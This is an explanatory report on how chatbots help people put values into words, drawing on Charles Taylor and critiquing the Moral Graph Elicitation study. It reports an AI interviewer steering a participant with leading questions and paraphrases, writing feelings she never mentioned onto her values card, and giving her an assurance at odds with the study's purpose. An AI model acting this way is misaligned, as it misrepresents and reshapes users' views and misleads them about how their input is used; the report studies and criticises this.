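# How conversational AI helps people put their values into words, and when it changes them

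## What it means to articulate a value

To articulate a value is to put it into words. A person may have felt the value or acted on it long before saying it. People often say what matters to them while using conversational AI to think through decisions about work, family and money. Some developers have built systems that interview users about their values and write down the result, for instance on a "values card", a short summary of a single value. Philosophers disagree about whether the words describe a value that was already complete or help form it, which matters in practice when an AI system supplies the words.

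In an invented case, a school offers one of its teachers the headship, and she declines. Some weeks later she talks the decision over with a chatbot and types, "I didn't want the stress." The chatbot answers, "You care about being present with your pupils." She replies, "Yes, exactly."

Her reply fits three explanations of what happened to her values in that exchange. They may not have changed, because she had cared about this all along and the chatbot found better words for it than she had. She may have got a new value from the chatbot. Or she may have started with something vaguer, an unease at the thought of leaving the classroom and a habit of staying behind with a child who was struggling, which the chatbot's sentence made more definite.

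### Value, preference, goal and rule

A value is something a person treats as worth honouring or living by, not only as a means to something else. If the teacher wants to be present with her pupils only because attentive teachers get better inspection reports, and would stop trying if there were no inspections, presence is not one of her values.

A preference is a ranking of options. A teacher may prefer younger classes to older ones as she prefers tea to coffee, and if that preference reverses next year, she has nothing to regret. A goal is an outcome that a person can finish achieving, such as getting every child in the class to read by June. Being present with pupils is a value rather than a goal because nobody finishes doing it. A rule tells a person what to do in a certain kind of situation, such as not to use e-mail during lessons. A teacher can follow that rule without caring about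 its purpose, and one who cares a great deal about its purpose will break it when a parent writes that a child has not come home.

Preferences and values are hard to tell apart in speech. "I didn't want the stress" is worded as a preference, and the teacher may mean only that she dislikes pressure. But she may also mean that she has seen pressure make her short with the children, and she does not want to be that person. People often give a plain reason for a choice they made for a nobler one, because the nobler reason sounds like boasting. So neither her plain sentence nor the chatbot's finer one is good evidence of whether she had a value or only a preference.

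### Strong evaluation

The philosopher Charles Taylor based much of his account of human agency on the difference between wanting something and considering it worthy. In *What is human agency?* (1985), he started from Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order and second-order desires. A first-order desire is a desire for something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have, or to be free of, a first-order desire. A smoker who wishes he did not crave cigarettes has both. Frankfurt held that second-order desires set persons apart from other agents. Taylor agreed, but thought that people evaluate their desires in two different ways.

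Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, illustrates Taylor's distinction between weak and strong evaluation with a day at the beach. Someone choosing between vanilla and strawberry ice cream simply takes whichever appeals more, which Taylor calls weak evaluation. While eating it, she sees a child drowning and goes to help. She sees saving a life as worthier than finishing an ice cream, and she would rather be someone who wants to save the child. It would be odd to explain her choice by saying only that the urge to rescue was the stronger of two urges. In strong evaluation, a person judges her own desires as higher or lower, noble or base, and not merely as stronger or weaker.

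A good way to tell a strong evaluation from a mere preference is to ask what happens when the desire goes away. Someone who wanted vanilla yesterday and wants strawberry today has no reason to keep choosing vanilla. But if she found one morning that she no longer cared about people who were drowning, she could not dismiss this as not feeling like it, and Meijer observes that such a change would be frightening. Strong evaluation also extends well beyond moral duty, to careers, emotions, characters and whole styles of life. The teacher would break no obligation by taking or declining the headship, but she can still regard one choice as the better way for her to live.

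Her first sentence appears to be weak evaluation, because her reason is that the job would have brought more strain than she likes. The chatbot's sentence is strong evaluation, because a teacher who cares about being present will think she has lost something if she ever stops caring. The exchange therefore made her wording more exact and also replaced a reason about comfort with one about worth. If she keeps the new reason, she has a standard she can fail to meet.

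Taylor goes further and holds that nobody can be a full human agent without strong evaluation. The chapter *Human agents as strong evaluators* (2008) reports his view that people without such a framework would be in an "identity crisis", and calls the label perhaps misleading. The universal claim is hard to establish, because one can always redescribe someone who claims to weigh only pleasures and pains as a person who values honesty about them. The teacher's case requires only that many choices involve strong evaluation and that people can tell, at least roughly, when theirs do.

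### The constitutive claim

Taylor's account of how words affect what people care about predates most of his writing on strong evaluation. In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, Taylor (1971) asks whether studying human beings is like reading a difficult text. An interpreter tries to state clearly a meaning that was present in a confused or fragmentary form. Taylor asks what has become clearer if the clear version does not mean exactly the same thing as the confused one.

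He begins his answer with the meaning that situations have for people, as when a remark is humiliating or an offer is tempting. Such meanings depend on contrast. An employee's manner towards a superior can strike us as deferential, respectful, cringing, mildly mocking or insolent, and we understand each description in relation to the others, so a finer distinction anywhere in the range changes what the nearby words mean. The teacher's word "present" also depends on a contrast, because a teacher can be in the room while thinking about the budget. Once she has the word, she may recognise as absence what she would previously have seen as just a bad afternoon.

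Feelings similarly depend on their context. We can't explain shame without mentioning shameful situations and the wish to hide, but to explain how this hiding differs from hiding from a gunman, we have to mention shame again. People learn these ideas together, by growing up among others who blame, admire and apologise to each other.

Taylor argues that people who acquire a richer vocabulary of emotion come to have a richer emotional life, not only richer descriptions of it, so the words do more than label feelings that were already there. A reader may find in a powerful novel an emotion she had not been aware of before, and Taylor doubts that anyone can neatly separate her new ability to identify it from a changed ability to feel it. But he also rejects the view that describing yourself a certain way, such as brave, is enough to make you so. He argues that people cannot make themselves fit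 just any description, and that others may rightly judge a description someone has gladly adopted to be inauthentic, in bad faith or wrong-headed.

The remaining claim, the constitutive one, is that how a person articulates a value partly makes that value what it is. A person who articulates well is trying to be faithful to something not yet fully formed, and she can fail. But Taylor argues that when she succeeds, she also changes it, because lucidity about oneself "changes the object known". In *Self-interpreting animals* (1985, online since 2012), he applies this thought to human beings in general, calling them self-interpreting animals. Scripter (2013) explains in *Moral Articulacy* that, on this view, the meanings in a person's understanding of herself are part of what she is, so someone who left them out would have failed to describe her.

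The 1971 essay also describes three levels of understanding that closely fit the chatbot case, though Taylor had social scientists in mind. The first is the person's situation as she lives it, which already has a meaning for her before she comments on it. The second is the language in which she understands it herself, and the third is somebody else's explanation of what she did. Taylor points out that an outside explanation clearer than her own understanding would change her behaviour if she adopted it. In the invented case, the chatbot gives the outside explanation, and the teacher adopts it when she says "yes, exactly". The explanation of why she refused the headship then becomes part of how she decides about the next offer.

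Taylor's constitutive claim is that what a person values consists partly in how she understands it, so the value and the words she uses for it are not fully separate. This is stronger than the claim that words have effects, which everyone can grant. A teacher who tells herself that she cares about presence may put her phone away more often because the words remind her to, but that is ordinary causation, and it leaves the value and the sentence as separate things. If the chatbot had said "you care about being needed by your pupils", and she had accepted that instead, then on Taylor's view she would have a different value. Being needed and being present call for different conduct when a child no longer needs her.

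The argument for this is philosophical and relies on experiences that readers are expected to recognise, such as a novel teaching someone an emotion. A critic can accept these experiences but explain them differently. Perhaps the person already had the emotion without noticing it, and the novel drew attention to it. Taylor replies that there is no neat line between noticing and changing. This shows how hard it would be to tell the two apart in a given life, but not quite that there is no difference between them. Taylor also says only "partly", and gives no measure of how large the part is. It may be small for a value that a person has acted on for thirty years and large for one that she has never tested.

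### Found or made

Unlike Taylor, some think that people find values they already have. On this view, the teacher's value is a fact about her, like her blood group, and the chatbot's sentence is either an accurate report of it or not. This explains why people searching for words try a phrase, say "no, that's not it", and try another, which would make little sense if there were nothing to get right. The view also fits a picture of language that *Introduction to the Book Symposium on The Language Animal by Charles Taylor* (Keding and Bohmann, 2017) traces through Taylor's reading of Hobbes, Locke and Condillac. In that picture, language is a tool for describing a world, and a self, that would be the same without it. Taylor accepts the picture for science, legal proceedings and other settings where people need unambiguous information, but he thinks it fails for self-reflection, where the description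 becomes part of what it describes. If people do find their values, an AI system that offers them words can wrong them only by misdescribing those values.

Others think that people make their values by choosing or committing themselves. On this view, the teacher values presence because she has now said yes to it, and nothing in her earlier life can show otherwise. This fits conversions and resolutions, in which someone takes up a way of living with little in the past to support it. Some words do make things true in this way. Keding and Bohmann relate Taylor's example of a registrar, who marries a couple by pronouncing them married. But the registrar's words work even if the couple is reluctant, whereas the teacher could say yes to "you care about being present" because she is tired or flattered, and be wrong. If saying yes to a value were enough to make it hers, she could not make this mistake,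 and a chatbot could never give anyone a value that was not really their own.

Taylor agrees with the finders that we can articulate a value wrongly, and with the makers that the words we choose affect it. In his later book *The Language Animal*, which Keding and Bohmann quote, he writes that discovery and invention are "two sides of the same coin". Blattberg disagrees in *What's Wrong with Hypergoods*. He argues that making a work of art and appreciating it are different activities, and that Taylor blurs them when he counts creating a meaning as a way of interpreting it. The objection is relevant to the teacher because it matters to her whether the chatbot interpreted her values or created them. One can accept Blattberg's distinction and still hold that writing a single sentence may involve both activities, as a translator both interprets a poem and writes one. But Taylor would still need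 to explain how much of each was involved, and the image of the coin doesn't do that.

Taylor's constitutive claim, that the way a person words a value partly makes it, is also in tension with his definition of strong evaluations, which Meijer quotes from *Sources of the Self*. Under that definition, strong evaluations rest on standards independent of our own desires, inclinations and choices. The most workable reading applies the constitutive claim to people's values and not to the worth of the things they value. The teacher's wording does not affect whether attention to children is good, but it partly determines whether such attention is one of her values, what exactly she understands by it and what place it has in her life.

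One can accept this without accepting Taylor's wider argument against naturalism, by which he means the view that the natural sciences can in principle fully explain human beings. He argues that the terms people need when they deliberate, such as "dignity" or "courage", have as strong a claim to describe something real as anything in physics. Scripter reports that Richard Rorty criticized Taylor for overlooking the possibility of a non-reductive naturalism, and that John McDowell and Owen Flanagan have each tried to develop a view of nature that includes human meanings. A naturalist of their kind can agree that the teacher's understanding of herself is part of what she values.

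### Where the chatbot's words come from

If the words people use to express a value can affect it, then how a chatbot produces those words matters. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that computes how likely each possible word or piece of a word is to come next in a text. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and computing again. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of human writing, which sets the probabilities, and then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. Whoever runs the service can also place instructions, called a system prompt, before the conversation. These affect every answer, and users do not normally see them.

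The words "present with your pupils" therefore come from what the teacher typed, how people write about teaching, which answers raters liked, and the instructions in force that day. If the operator's system prompt tells the model to help users find meaning in their work, the model is likely to write "you care about being present with your pupils". With a system prompt for a stress-management service, it might answer the same message with "you care about protecting your health", and the teacher might say "yes, exactly" to that as well.

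*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compares "intrinsic" with "prompted" values in language models. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), the experimenters wrote definitions of values into the system prompt before the model advised a user. They also had the model state, for each of ten values, whether advice in a given situation should encourage it, discourage it or do neither. They scored these answers +1, −1 and 0 so that they could compare the model's declared leanings with the advice it went on to give. Models also pick up less visible leanings from their training text. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), a study of the early model GPT-3, argues that language models often reproduce a Western habit of sorting values into right and wrong, which fits poorly with traditions built on harmony, such as Confucianism and Daoism. GPT-3 is many generations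 old and later models may not share its particular faults, but they too learn from some body of text and from somebody's idea of a good answer.

### How psychologists measure values

Psychologists who want to compare the values of many people usually supply the words themselves. The most widely used scheme, by the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz, has ten broad values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, tend to go together, while values on opposite sides, such as power and universalism, tend to conflict. His Portrait Values Questionnaire briefly describes imaginary people and what matters to them. Respondents mark on a six-point scale how much each person is like them, rather than rating the abstract words. Researchers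 average the answers for each value and usually subtract the respondent's overall average, because some people say "like me" to nearly everything. Later versions of the scheme divide some values more finely. *EAVIT* (2025), which presents a method for identifying values in text, lists self-direction in thought (having one's own ideas and interests) separately from self-direction in action (determining what one does).

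The teacher's value would probably fall under benevolence, which covers care for the people one deals with every day. She might well have scored high on it before she spoke to the chatbot and no higher afterwards, even if the conversation changed how she understands her work. A questionnaire with fixed wording can show that people have moved towards or away from a broad value, but it is poorly suited to detecting a change in what a particular person means by caring.

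Taylor made a related complaint about opinion surveys in 1971. Researchers who ask people to agree or disagree with a list of statements have already decided which statements express the values in question, and critics can dispute their choice. Defenders of surveys answered that the origin of the statements does not matter as long as agreement with them reliably correlates with something else, such as voting. This is a good defense when researchers compare two groups, or the same people before and after a conversation. If everyone answers the same questions and only one group has talked to the AI system, the origin of the questions cannot explain a difference between the groups, though it can still limit what researchers can conclude from that difference.

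## An interview about what people attend to when they choose well

An interviewer, unlike a fixed questionnaire, can ask a teacher what she means by caring about her pupils. The interviewer must then put her answers in a form that other people can read and compare. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) use a language model for both tasks. Their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, is the most fully specified of its kind, with written definitions, a documented interview and a trial on 500 people.

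Klingefjord and colleagues designed the interview mainly to supply training material for chatbots, and only secondarily to help people understand themselves. Developers often train a chatbot using a short list of written principles as well as ratings of answers. The researchers wanted the public to have a say in this, but thought that earlier consultations had produced statements too vague to use. One such exercise, in which people submitted principles and voted on them, presented "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice" as shared values. The first sounds like an aspiration and the second like a policy, and two people who vote for the same statement may want different things from it. The researchers therefore looked for a definition of a value strict enough that a reader could tell whether a chatbot's answer followed a particular value.

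### From criteria to values

Much of the theory comes from an earlier draft by one of the three, *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (Edelman, 2021). Edelman begins by objecting that economists often infer what is good for people from what they choose, even though people can only choose among the options they have noticed. He gives the example of saying something witty to colleagues. Before he picks a remark, he has already spent a while looking for witty things to say. Had he looked for kind things instead, he would have had different remarks to pick from. He thinks this earlier choice, about where to put his attention, reveals more about him than his choice of remark.

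The 2024 paper calls a criterion of this sort an attentional policy, meaning something a person pays attention to when making a choice. Attention is limited, so each policy leaves less for others. For example, Edelman would like his speech to be kind, tactful, humble, precise and inspiring, but he can't manage all five at once.

Many attentional policies have nothing to do with values. A driver watches the road to avoid crashing, and an employee speaks carefully because her boss fires people who don't. Edelman compares them with someone who decides to be more honest with his friends, then finds that the friendships grow closer and that a friend is unexpectedly helpful. The driver and the employee pay attention to get a result. The honest man gets results too, but he takes them as signs that honesty is part of the kind of friendship he wants.

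Klingefjord and colleagues call a criterion a constitutive attentional policy when the person considers attending to it part of living well, not merely instrumental. For example, someone choosing a restaurant to catch up with a dear friend checks that the place is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the intimacy is something she wants to honour. Their final definition of a value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice.

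A choice is meaningful when such policies play a major part in it, which makes it Taylor's strong evaluation applied to a single decision. Edelman's draft uses an example to show why we can't identify a meaningful choice from the outward choice alone. Janet takes a miserable job and explains that she believes in taking responsibility for her family. If that value guided her, she will have considered the job among many ways of taking responsibility, but if she was desperate to feed her children, she will have looked only at jobs. Either search could lead her to the same job, but Edelman would count taking it as an expression of her values only if responsibility guided the search.

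Edelman also proposes ways of telling constitutive policies from instrumental ones. An interviewer can ask why the person attends to something. One or two reasons that point to a single result, such as keeping a job, suggest an instrumental policy. Someone describing a value tends to give scattered reasons and to feel that she has only begun to find them. The interviewer can also ask whether the person would gladly stop if he could get the same result another way. For example, would the honest friend be glad to stop opening up if he could magically have the same closeness without it? A third test is whether the person would let a clone take over. Most drivers would let a clone watch the road, but few people would send one to have the conversation with their friend. Edelman reports that these signs almost always agree, though the draft gives no data for this.

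Edelman uses "constitutive" to mean that attending to certain things is part of living well, whereas Taylor's constitutive claim is that putting a value into words is part of what makes it that value. Klingefjord and colleagues take from Taylor the idea that values are a language for judging options, but they define a value by a pattern of attention, which a person can have without ever describing it. An interviewer can therefore describe the value accurately or inaccurately. If Taylor is right, the interview may also change the value.

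### Three cards for honesty

A values card describes one value with a title, a short instruction and a list of attentional policies. Klingefjord and colleagues show three cards for values that would all be called honesty, titled "Epistemic Humility", "Honest Exchange" and "Embodied Authenticity".

Suppose a man asks a friend for her honest opinion of his first novel. A friend who lives by epistemic humility attends to the limits of what she knows, so she will tell him that she has read only half of it and rarely reads thrillers. One who lives by honest exchange attends to how her words might mislead and to openings for the other person to speak. She will notice that "slow" could sound like "boring", and will ask him what he was aiming for. One who lives by embodied authenticity attends to sensations of openness or constriction while speaking, and will stop partway through saying "I loved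 it" because the words feel false. The three friends might even doubt one another's honesty, since the third may blurt out a judgement that the first would consider unfounded.

The single word therefore hides differences that matter to the people concerned and to anyone training a chatbot to be "honest". In a talk with the same title as the paper, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, a co-author told his audience that they could ignore a card's title and description, which the model generates, because the attentional policies are the important part. But the model also puts the attentional policies into words during the interview.

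### How the interview runs

The participant first chooses one of three questions someone might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to deal with a ten-year-old who sits at his computer instead of doing his homework. The third is what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. The interviewer, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4, then asks what ChatGPT should consider in its response.

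People seldom answer with anything like an attentional policy. They give a goal, a rule or a slogan, and the chatbot's instructions contain four strategies for getting further:

- **Similar choices.** The chatbot usually starts by asking what the participant pays attention to when she chooses by the value she is trying to express.
- **The good underlying a rule.** If she answers with a rule or slogan, it asks what good thing the rule is there to enable. A teacher who never reads e-mail during lessons would get this question.
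- **Personal history.** If she can't say, it asks for a time when she lived by this value or a similar one, and what she paid attention to then.
- **Role models.** If no story comes to mind, it asks about someone she admires for living this way, and what that person would notice.

*OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report on the trial, gives examples of where such questions can lead. The institute is the research organisation behind the method, and "DFT" stands for Democratic Fine-Tuning, its name for the whole project. A participant who wants ChatGPT to send the girl to a local religious leader may turn out to care that she has wise mentors in her life. The slogan "Her body, her choice" may rest on the thought that people have to live with the decisions they make. According to a footnote, a rule does not always have a value behind it, and the chatbot then "tends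 to find something else that really matters to the user". This is awkward for the method, because a procedure that nearly always ends with a card will produce one even for people who had only a rule to offer.

Once the chatbot has some attentional policies, it is instructed to check that they are constitutive and not merely instrumental. A separate prompt then turns the policies into a card. The participant can ask for changes until she is satisfied, but if the system already has an equivalent card from someone else, it shows her that one instead of her own.

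On paper, this approach is more careful than that of the chatbot in the teacher's case, which named her value after a single remark. A chatbot following these instructions would first have asked her what she notices when a lesson is going well. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Our Tech*, a page about its tools, claims that its chatbot double-checks that it is "not incepting values in people's minds", that is, planting them there.

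### One participant's words and the model's

The 2024 paper prints one interview in full. The participant chose the abortion question, and her opening answer had the most ideological automatic rating of all the opening answers to it. She wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that life is sacred to God and that an abortion would be murder. She typed six more messages before the chatbot showed her a card titled "Religious Adherence", with the instruction that ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs.

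| Line on the card | Nearest thing she had typed | Origin of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Situations where the user's religious beliefs guide their decisions" | She looks to the Bible for guidance. | Shared. The chatbot had earlier asked for a time when her faith "guided" her. |
| "Feelings of loyalty and blessing when adhering to religious principles" | She had been scared and worried, and the Bible makes her more confident. | The model's. She never mentioned loyalty or blessing. |
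| "Actions that align with the user's religious beliefs" | Consulting the Bible helps her be "more aligned" in her values. | The model's. She used the word only after the chatbot asked whether she felt "more aligned". |
| "Consequences of not adhering to religious beliefs" | She had not considered the full outcome of her actions. | Mixed. She spoke of what an action leads to, and the card is about what disobedience leads to. |

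The chatbot introduced its own wording well before the card. In each of its six earlier replies, it restated what she had said, usually in smoother language, and then asked a question. When she recalled once thinking she was pregnant, she wrote that she would have had an abortion because she was in college and more concerned about herself. The chatbot replied that she seemed to have been torn between her situation and her faith, though she had not said she was torn. Later it asked whether the things she attended to "open up new possibilities", and she used the same phrase to answer that they would.

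The card also omits her most specific statement about her attention, that she now thinks of how others would feel and does not just focus on herself. This is a promising candidate for a value by the paper's definition, because it describes where her attention goes, marks a change she is glad of, and came in answer to an open question. The policies listed in its place would suit almost any believer of any religion. "Actions that align with the user's religious beliefs" gives a chatbot little guidance, though Klingefjord and colleagues claim that attentional policies on cards are never vague.

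The check for merely instrumental criteria is hard to find in the conversation. The closest match is two leading questions, about whether consulting the Bible makes her more confident and more aligned with her values, and she says yes to both. For a benefit like confidence, an interviewer following Edelman's draft would ask whether she would keep reading the Bible if she could be just as confident without it.

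She answered the card with "Yes exactly", but immediately added that it should apply only to Christians, since encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to keep their faith would violate her own. The chatbot did not change its wording, and told her that the card was specific to her and would not guide interactions with all users. When she said she was not satisfied, the chatbot asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT. She agreed, "but only with fellow Christians", and the interview ended there. The chatbot's assurance does not fit the study's purpose of building one shared set of values for a model that everybody would use. Her value went into the part of that set concerned with religion.

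One transcript cannot show how often such things happened, and this one began with an unusually fixed position. The questions drew out an episode from the participant's life and a concern for others that her opening slogan had not contained, but the drafting step then lost most of this. This is a more modest description than the authors give, as they count the transcript as a success in gathering her constitutive attentional policies.

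### Votes on which value is wiser

In the second half of the method, participants compare the cards and judge which values are wiser, so that a chatbot has a basis for choosing which one to follow. Klingefjord and colleagues define "wiser" narrowly. A person considers value A wiser than value B in some context if, once she has learned to choose by A, she no longer needs B there. A might clarify what was really important about B, or balance B against something else that matters.

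Each participant reads three short first-person stories that GPT-4 wrote about people who moved from one card to another. For each story, they answer yes, no or not sure when asked whether the person became wiser. Before writing a story, GPT-4 identifies what both values are really about, then what the move clarified, then how each attentional policy changed. In the printed example, the narrator used to push himself through routines in the name of discipline and felt exhausted. After a chat with a friend about astronomy excites him, he reads for hours without forcing himself and concludes that curiosity leads to growth in a more enjoyable way.

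Where people broadly agree, the system draws an arrow from one card to the other and labels it with the context, such as "when motivation is an issue". If a substantial minority thinks the arrow should point the other way, or if answers vary too much, it draws no arrow. The resulting network is called the moral graph. Formally, it consists of scenarios *S*, contexts *C*, users *U*, values *V* and edges *E*, which are the arrows and represent judgements about which value is wiser in which context. The method is a function that takes (*S*, *U*) and returns (*C*, *V*, *E*).

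To find the leading values, the researchers ran PageRank on the graph, an algorithm that search engines used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. If some participants think A is wiser than B, and others think D is wiser than A, then D also gains from the votes that A received. The researchers hoped this would bring out experience that a simple vote count would hide. In the abortion scenario, participants in 60 conversations said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common card among them, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of these conversations. As more votes came in, it rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in the ranking by direct votes. The researchers present this result, from one card in one scenario, only as some evidence that the method works as they hoped.

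### The 2023 trial

The trial ran in 2023 with an OpenAI grant, and its results are for a chatbot running on GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced. The 500 participants matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Half finished the whole process, including the interview and votes, within 15 minutes. The trial produced 85 distinct values and 100 edges between them, and 97% of participants reached a card.

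Afterwards, 89.1% said they felt well represented. In the October 2023 report, 71% of participants said the process had clarified their thinking. According to the report, people also came out with a better idea of what was important to them than they had going in, and Republicans said so more often than Democrats. If these answers are accurate, that is a remarkable result for a quarter of an hour. But people who had just acquired a neat formulation would probably say the same whether or not it described values they already held, so the answers alone cannot show whether the process clarified people's values or gave them new ones.

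The researchers also ran two comparison studies of 300 people each on Pol.is, a website where participants submit short statements and vote on one another's. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every question the researchers considered relevant to legitimacy, including whether people trusted the process. But the Pol.is participants had no interviewer asking about their lives, so the higher scores may reflect people's enjoyment of the attention rather than the quality of the cards. A study could separate the two by giving other participants an equally friendly conversation that didn't produce a card.

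Two further results are open to interpretations other than the paper's. Each participant saw her own card between two neighbours in the graph, one that other people had voted wiser and one that they had voted less wise, and 89% agreed that their value's position was fair. But an appendix describes this figure as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. That is a much stronger claim, because a person can accept that a vote was fair and still prefer the side that lost.

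The other result concerns whether cards apply in new situations. Participants saw a mixture of cards from their own scenario and the other two, and picked those that would be wise to apply in theirs. They chose cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from the others 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values generalise. But they also hold that values depend heavily on context, in which case people considering abortion should choose cards made for that scenario somewhat more often than cards made for another. The values may really generalise, or the cards may be general enough to sound right anywhere. The system had also selected cards that resembled each participant's own, which would narrow any gap between the two groups of cards.

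### Whether people can fabricate a value

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that values in their format are "somewhat more difficult to fabricate" than slogans. They reason that only someone who regularly lives by a value knows firsthand what a person attends to when living by it. A speech can persuade people to say they value honesty without teaching them how it feels to search for words a friend can't misread. The researchers limit the claim to well-meaning participants who repeat a slogan without much thought, and exclude people who lie on purpose.

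The argument is a good one where the person supplies the details. Edelman's draft describes how an interviewer could use those details. Someone who says she tries to be vulnerable with others should be able to name recent chances to be vulnerable, including some she let pass. She should also know when vulnerability is out of place. Edelman doesn't try it with his father, or when giving directions to a stranger. Someone who had only recently picked up the word would struggle with such questions. Even so, Edelman admits that such information is "much harder to verify" than records of what people bought or how they voted.

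In the printed interview, the model wrote the list of attentional policies, and the participant only had to recognise it. Someone who could never have written a convincing list may still agree with one, so the knowledge that was supposed to make fabrication difficult was not needed. The card was also not based on a past choice. The one episode she recalled was a pregnancy scare in which, by her own account, she would have acted against the faith that the card describes. Her later change of mind may well be sincere, but she was not asked for any decision she had made differently because of it.

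The paper's test of the claim does not settle the matter either. The researchers had a language model rate how ideological each participant's first message was, then sorted the participants into three groups by rating. They compared how strongly each group felt that the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about, and found no difference. This shows that people who open with slogans do not feel that the interview has tricked them. To find out whether a value is hard to fabricate, researchers would have to ask some participants to claim a value they don't hold and see how many end up with a plausible card.

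### What the authors concede about the model

GPT-4 could influence the outcome directly because it writes the stories about people becoming wiser. The paper acknowledges that this makes the method "susceptible to model bias" and calls for more work on how far a convincing story can sway participants. In the astronomy story, for example, the narrator is miserable under discipline and happy with curiosity, so a reader has little reason to answer no. If GPT-4 had written about a boy with a dozen half-finished hobbies who finds contentment in daily practice, the same reader might have voted for discipline. The paper suggests replacing the invented stories with real ones from participants' conversations.

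They admit this about the stories, but it applies at least as much to the interview. The same model chose the questions, restated the answers and drafted the cards, and participants then voted on stories built from those cards. Any bias in the drafting would therefore affect the graph even if every story came from someone's real life.

Another limitation listed in the paper is that a card may not reflect its owner's own values. The interview asks what ChatGPT should consider, and the best values for a chatbot may differ from the best values for a person. Someone may want a chatbot to stay neutral about abortion without wanting to be neutral herself. The paper also lists two other limitations: all the participants were American, and the method can't resolve conflicts that come down to who wins and who loses. Finally, the participants judged only the process, and the 2023 report predicts that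 satisfaction will fall once a moral graph has consequences that some of them dislike.

### The authors' later work

The planned next step was to train a model on a moral graph. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord raised $5,550 through the funding site Manifund to do this with an open-source model, starting with artificially generated training data. The group has since shifted its focus from collecting values to building institutions that would act on them. In June 2025 the Meaning Alignment Institute published a proposal for "market intermediaries" and announced an experiment. Edelman explains the idea in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*, a podcast interview from later that year. An intermediary might group together ten thousand people who use a chatbot for learning or personal growth, and pay the chatbot's developer more if they do learn or grow.

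The interview with Rutt is mainly about a paper on "full-stack alignment", the project of aligning AI systems together with markets, courts and democracies. The paper proposes that AI systems and these institutions both use "thick models of value", which are representations with enough structure to show what somebody's value or norm consists in. For values, Edelman still favours attentional policies, and still collects them by asking people about past choices that felt right or were hard to make. For norms, he prefers a collaborator's model, which infers a rule from the moments when people put their own goals aside, for instance to hold a door open.

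Rutt asked Edelman how such a scheme keeps its designers' values from slipping in unnoticed. Edelman answered that one can test what the format is able to express. It should be able to express values people already know they hold, but not strings of words that aren't values. This test would detect a format that couldn't express loyalty, for example, but it would not have detected the problem with the card in the printed interview, which fitted the format and attributed to a woman feelings she had never mentioned.

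Edelman also told Rutt that people who open with "abortion is murder" give a very different account of what matters to them within five to eight minutes. The printed interview only partly supports this. The woman went on to talk about fear and about other people's feelings, but she ended by refusing to endorse any faith except her own.

One of the proposals is a "value stewardship" agent that would learn what its owner cares about and act for her, for instance by choosing guests for a house she rents out. It would hand the hard cases back to her. Edelman wants such an agent to help its owner become wiser without planting values from outside, which it might do by pointing out situations she has not considered, such as one in which her honesty would be tactless. That is gentler than offering her a ready-made statement of her values, although somebody still has to choose which situations to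 point out. The agent would also work from its own written notes on her values. If those notes contained a phrase she had accepted without much thought, that phrase would affect which guests the agent chose.

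## What makes an AI a co-author

In the interview that Klingefjord and colleagues printed, the participant supplied a memory of a pregnancy scare, and the model supplied the questions and most of the wording on her card. It seems natural to call the model a co-author of the card, though a co-author has to do more than affect what someone says about themselves. Even a cup of tea can do that, by putting them in the mood to talk.

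In this report, an AI system is a co-author of an articulation if it supplies some of the content, such as which concerns appear, which words describe them, or how wide a range of choices the resulting standard covers. The system need not intend or understand anything to be a co-author, and its contribution may be good or bad. If Taylor is right that putting a value into words partly determines what the value is, then a system that contributes to the wording also helps determine the value.

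### From asking to inferring

Suppose the teacher who declined the headship has a longer conversation about it with the chatbot. The chatbot could ask, select, paraphrase, draft or infer, listed roughly from the action that supplies the least of the result to the one that supplies the most.

A chatbot can shape a person's answer just by asking questions, even when every word of the answer is hers. Suppose she turned down a new job and the chatbot asks, "What would you have missed?" The question presupposes that she would have missed something, and that the reason for her refusal lies in her present work rather than in the new job. She can reply "Nothing, really", but going along with the question is easier. A question also limits what counts as an answer. "I was tired that month" answers "Why did you say no?", but not "Which of your values did the job conflict with?" A system built to elicit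 values will tend to ask the second question, so a refusal that came from tiredness may end up explained as a matter of principle.

Some philosophers have proposed a "Socratic" assistant, which questions users about their moral views and leaves the conclusions to them. Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, point out that even this assistant judges users' answers for empirical, conceptual, logical and ethical rigour. They suspect that the emphasis on logic favours cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are beliefs that can be true or false, and leaves less room for emotion. If the teacher said that leaving the classroom "just felt wrong", such an assistant would probably ask for her reasons, even though that feeling might be the most accurate account she gives of her values.

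The chatbot contributes more when it chooses what to follow up. Say she types a long paragraph that mentions budget meetings, her mother's illness, the salary, and a boy who stays behind after lessons because he doesn't want to go home. The chatbot replies, "Tell me about the boy." The next ten minutes will be about pupils, even though the chatbot has added no description of her. If it had asked about her mother instead, she might have ended up with a value about family.

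Then the chatbot begins to paraphrase. She writes that as head she would have been in her office while the boy waited in the corridor, and it answers, "So you would have felt absent." She had described where she would be, and "absent" makes that a failing. *Knowing oneself through and with AI* (Osler, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a user tells a chatbot about an uncomfortable conversation at work and it replies that she was brave. She might never have judged her own conduct that way. Paraphrases are easy to overlook as contributions because the chatbot presents them as what the user has just said.

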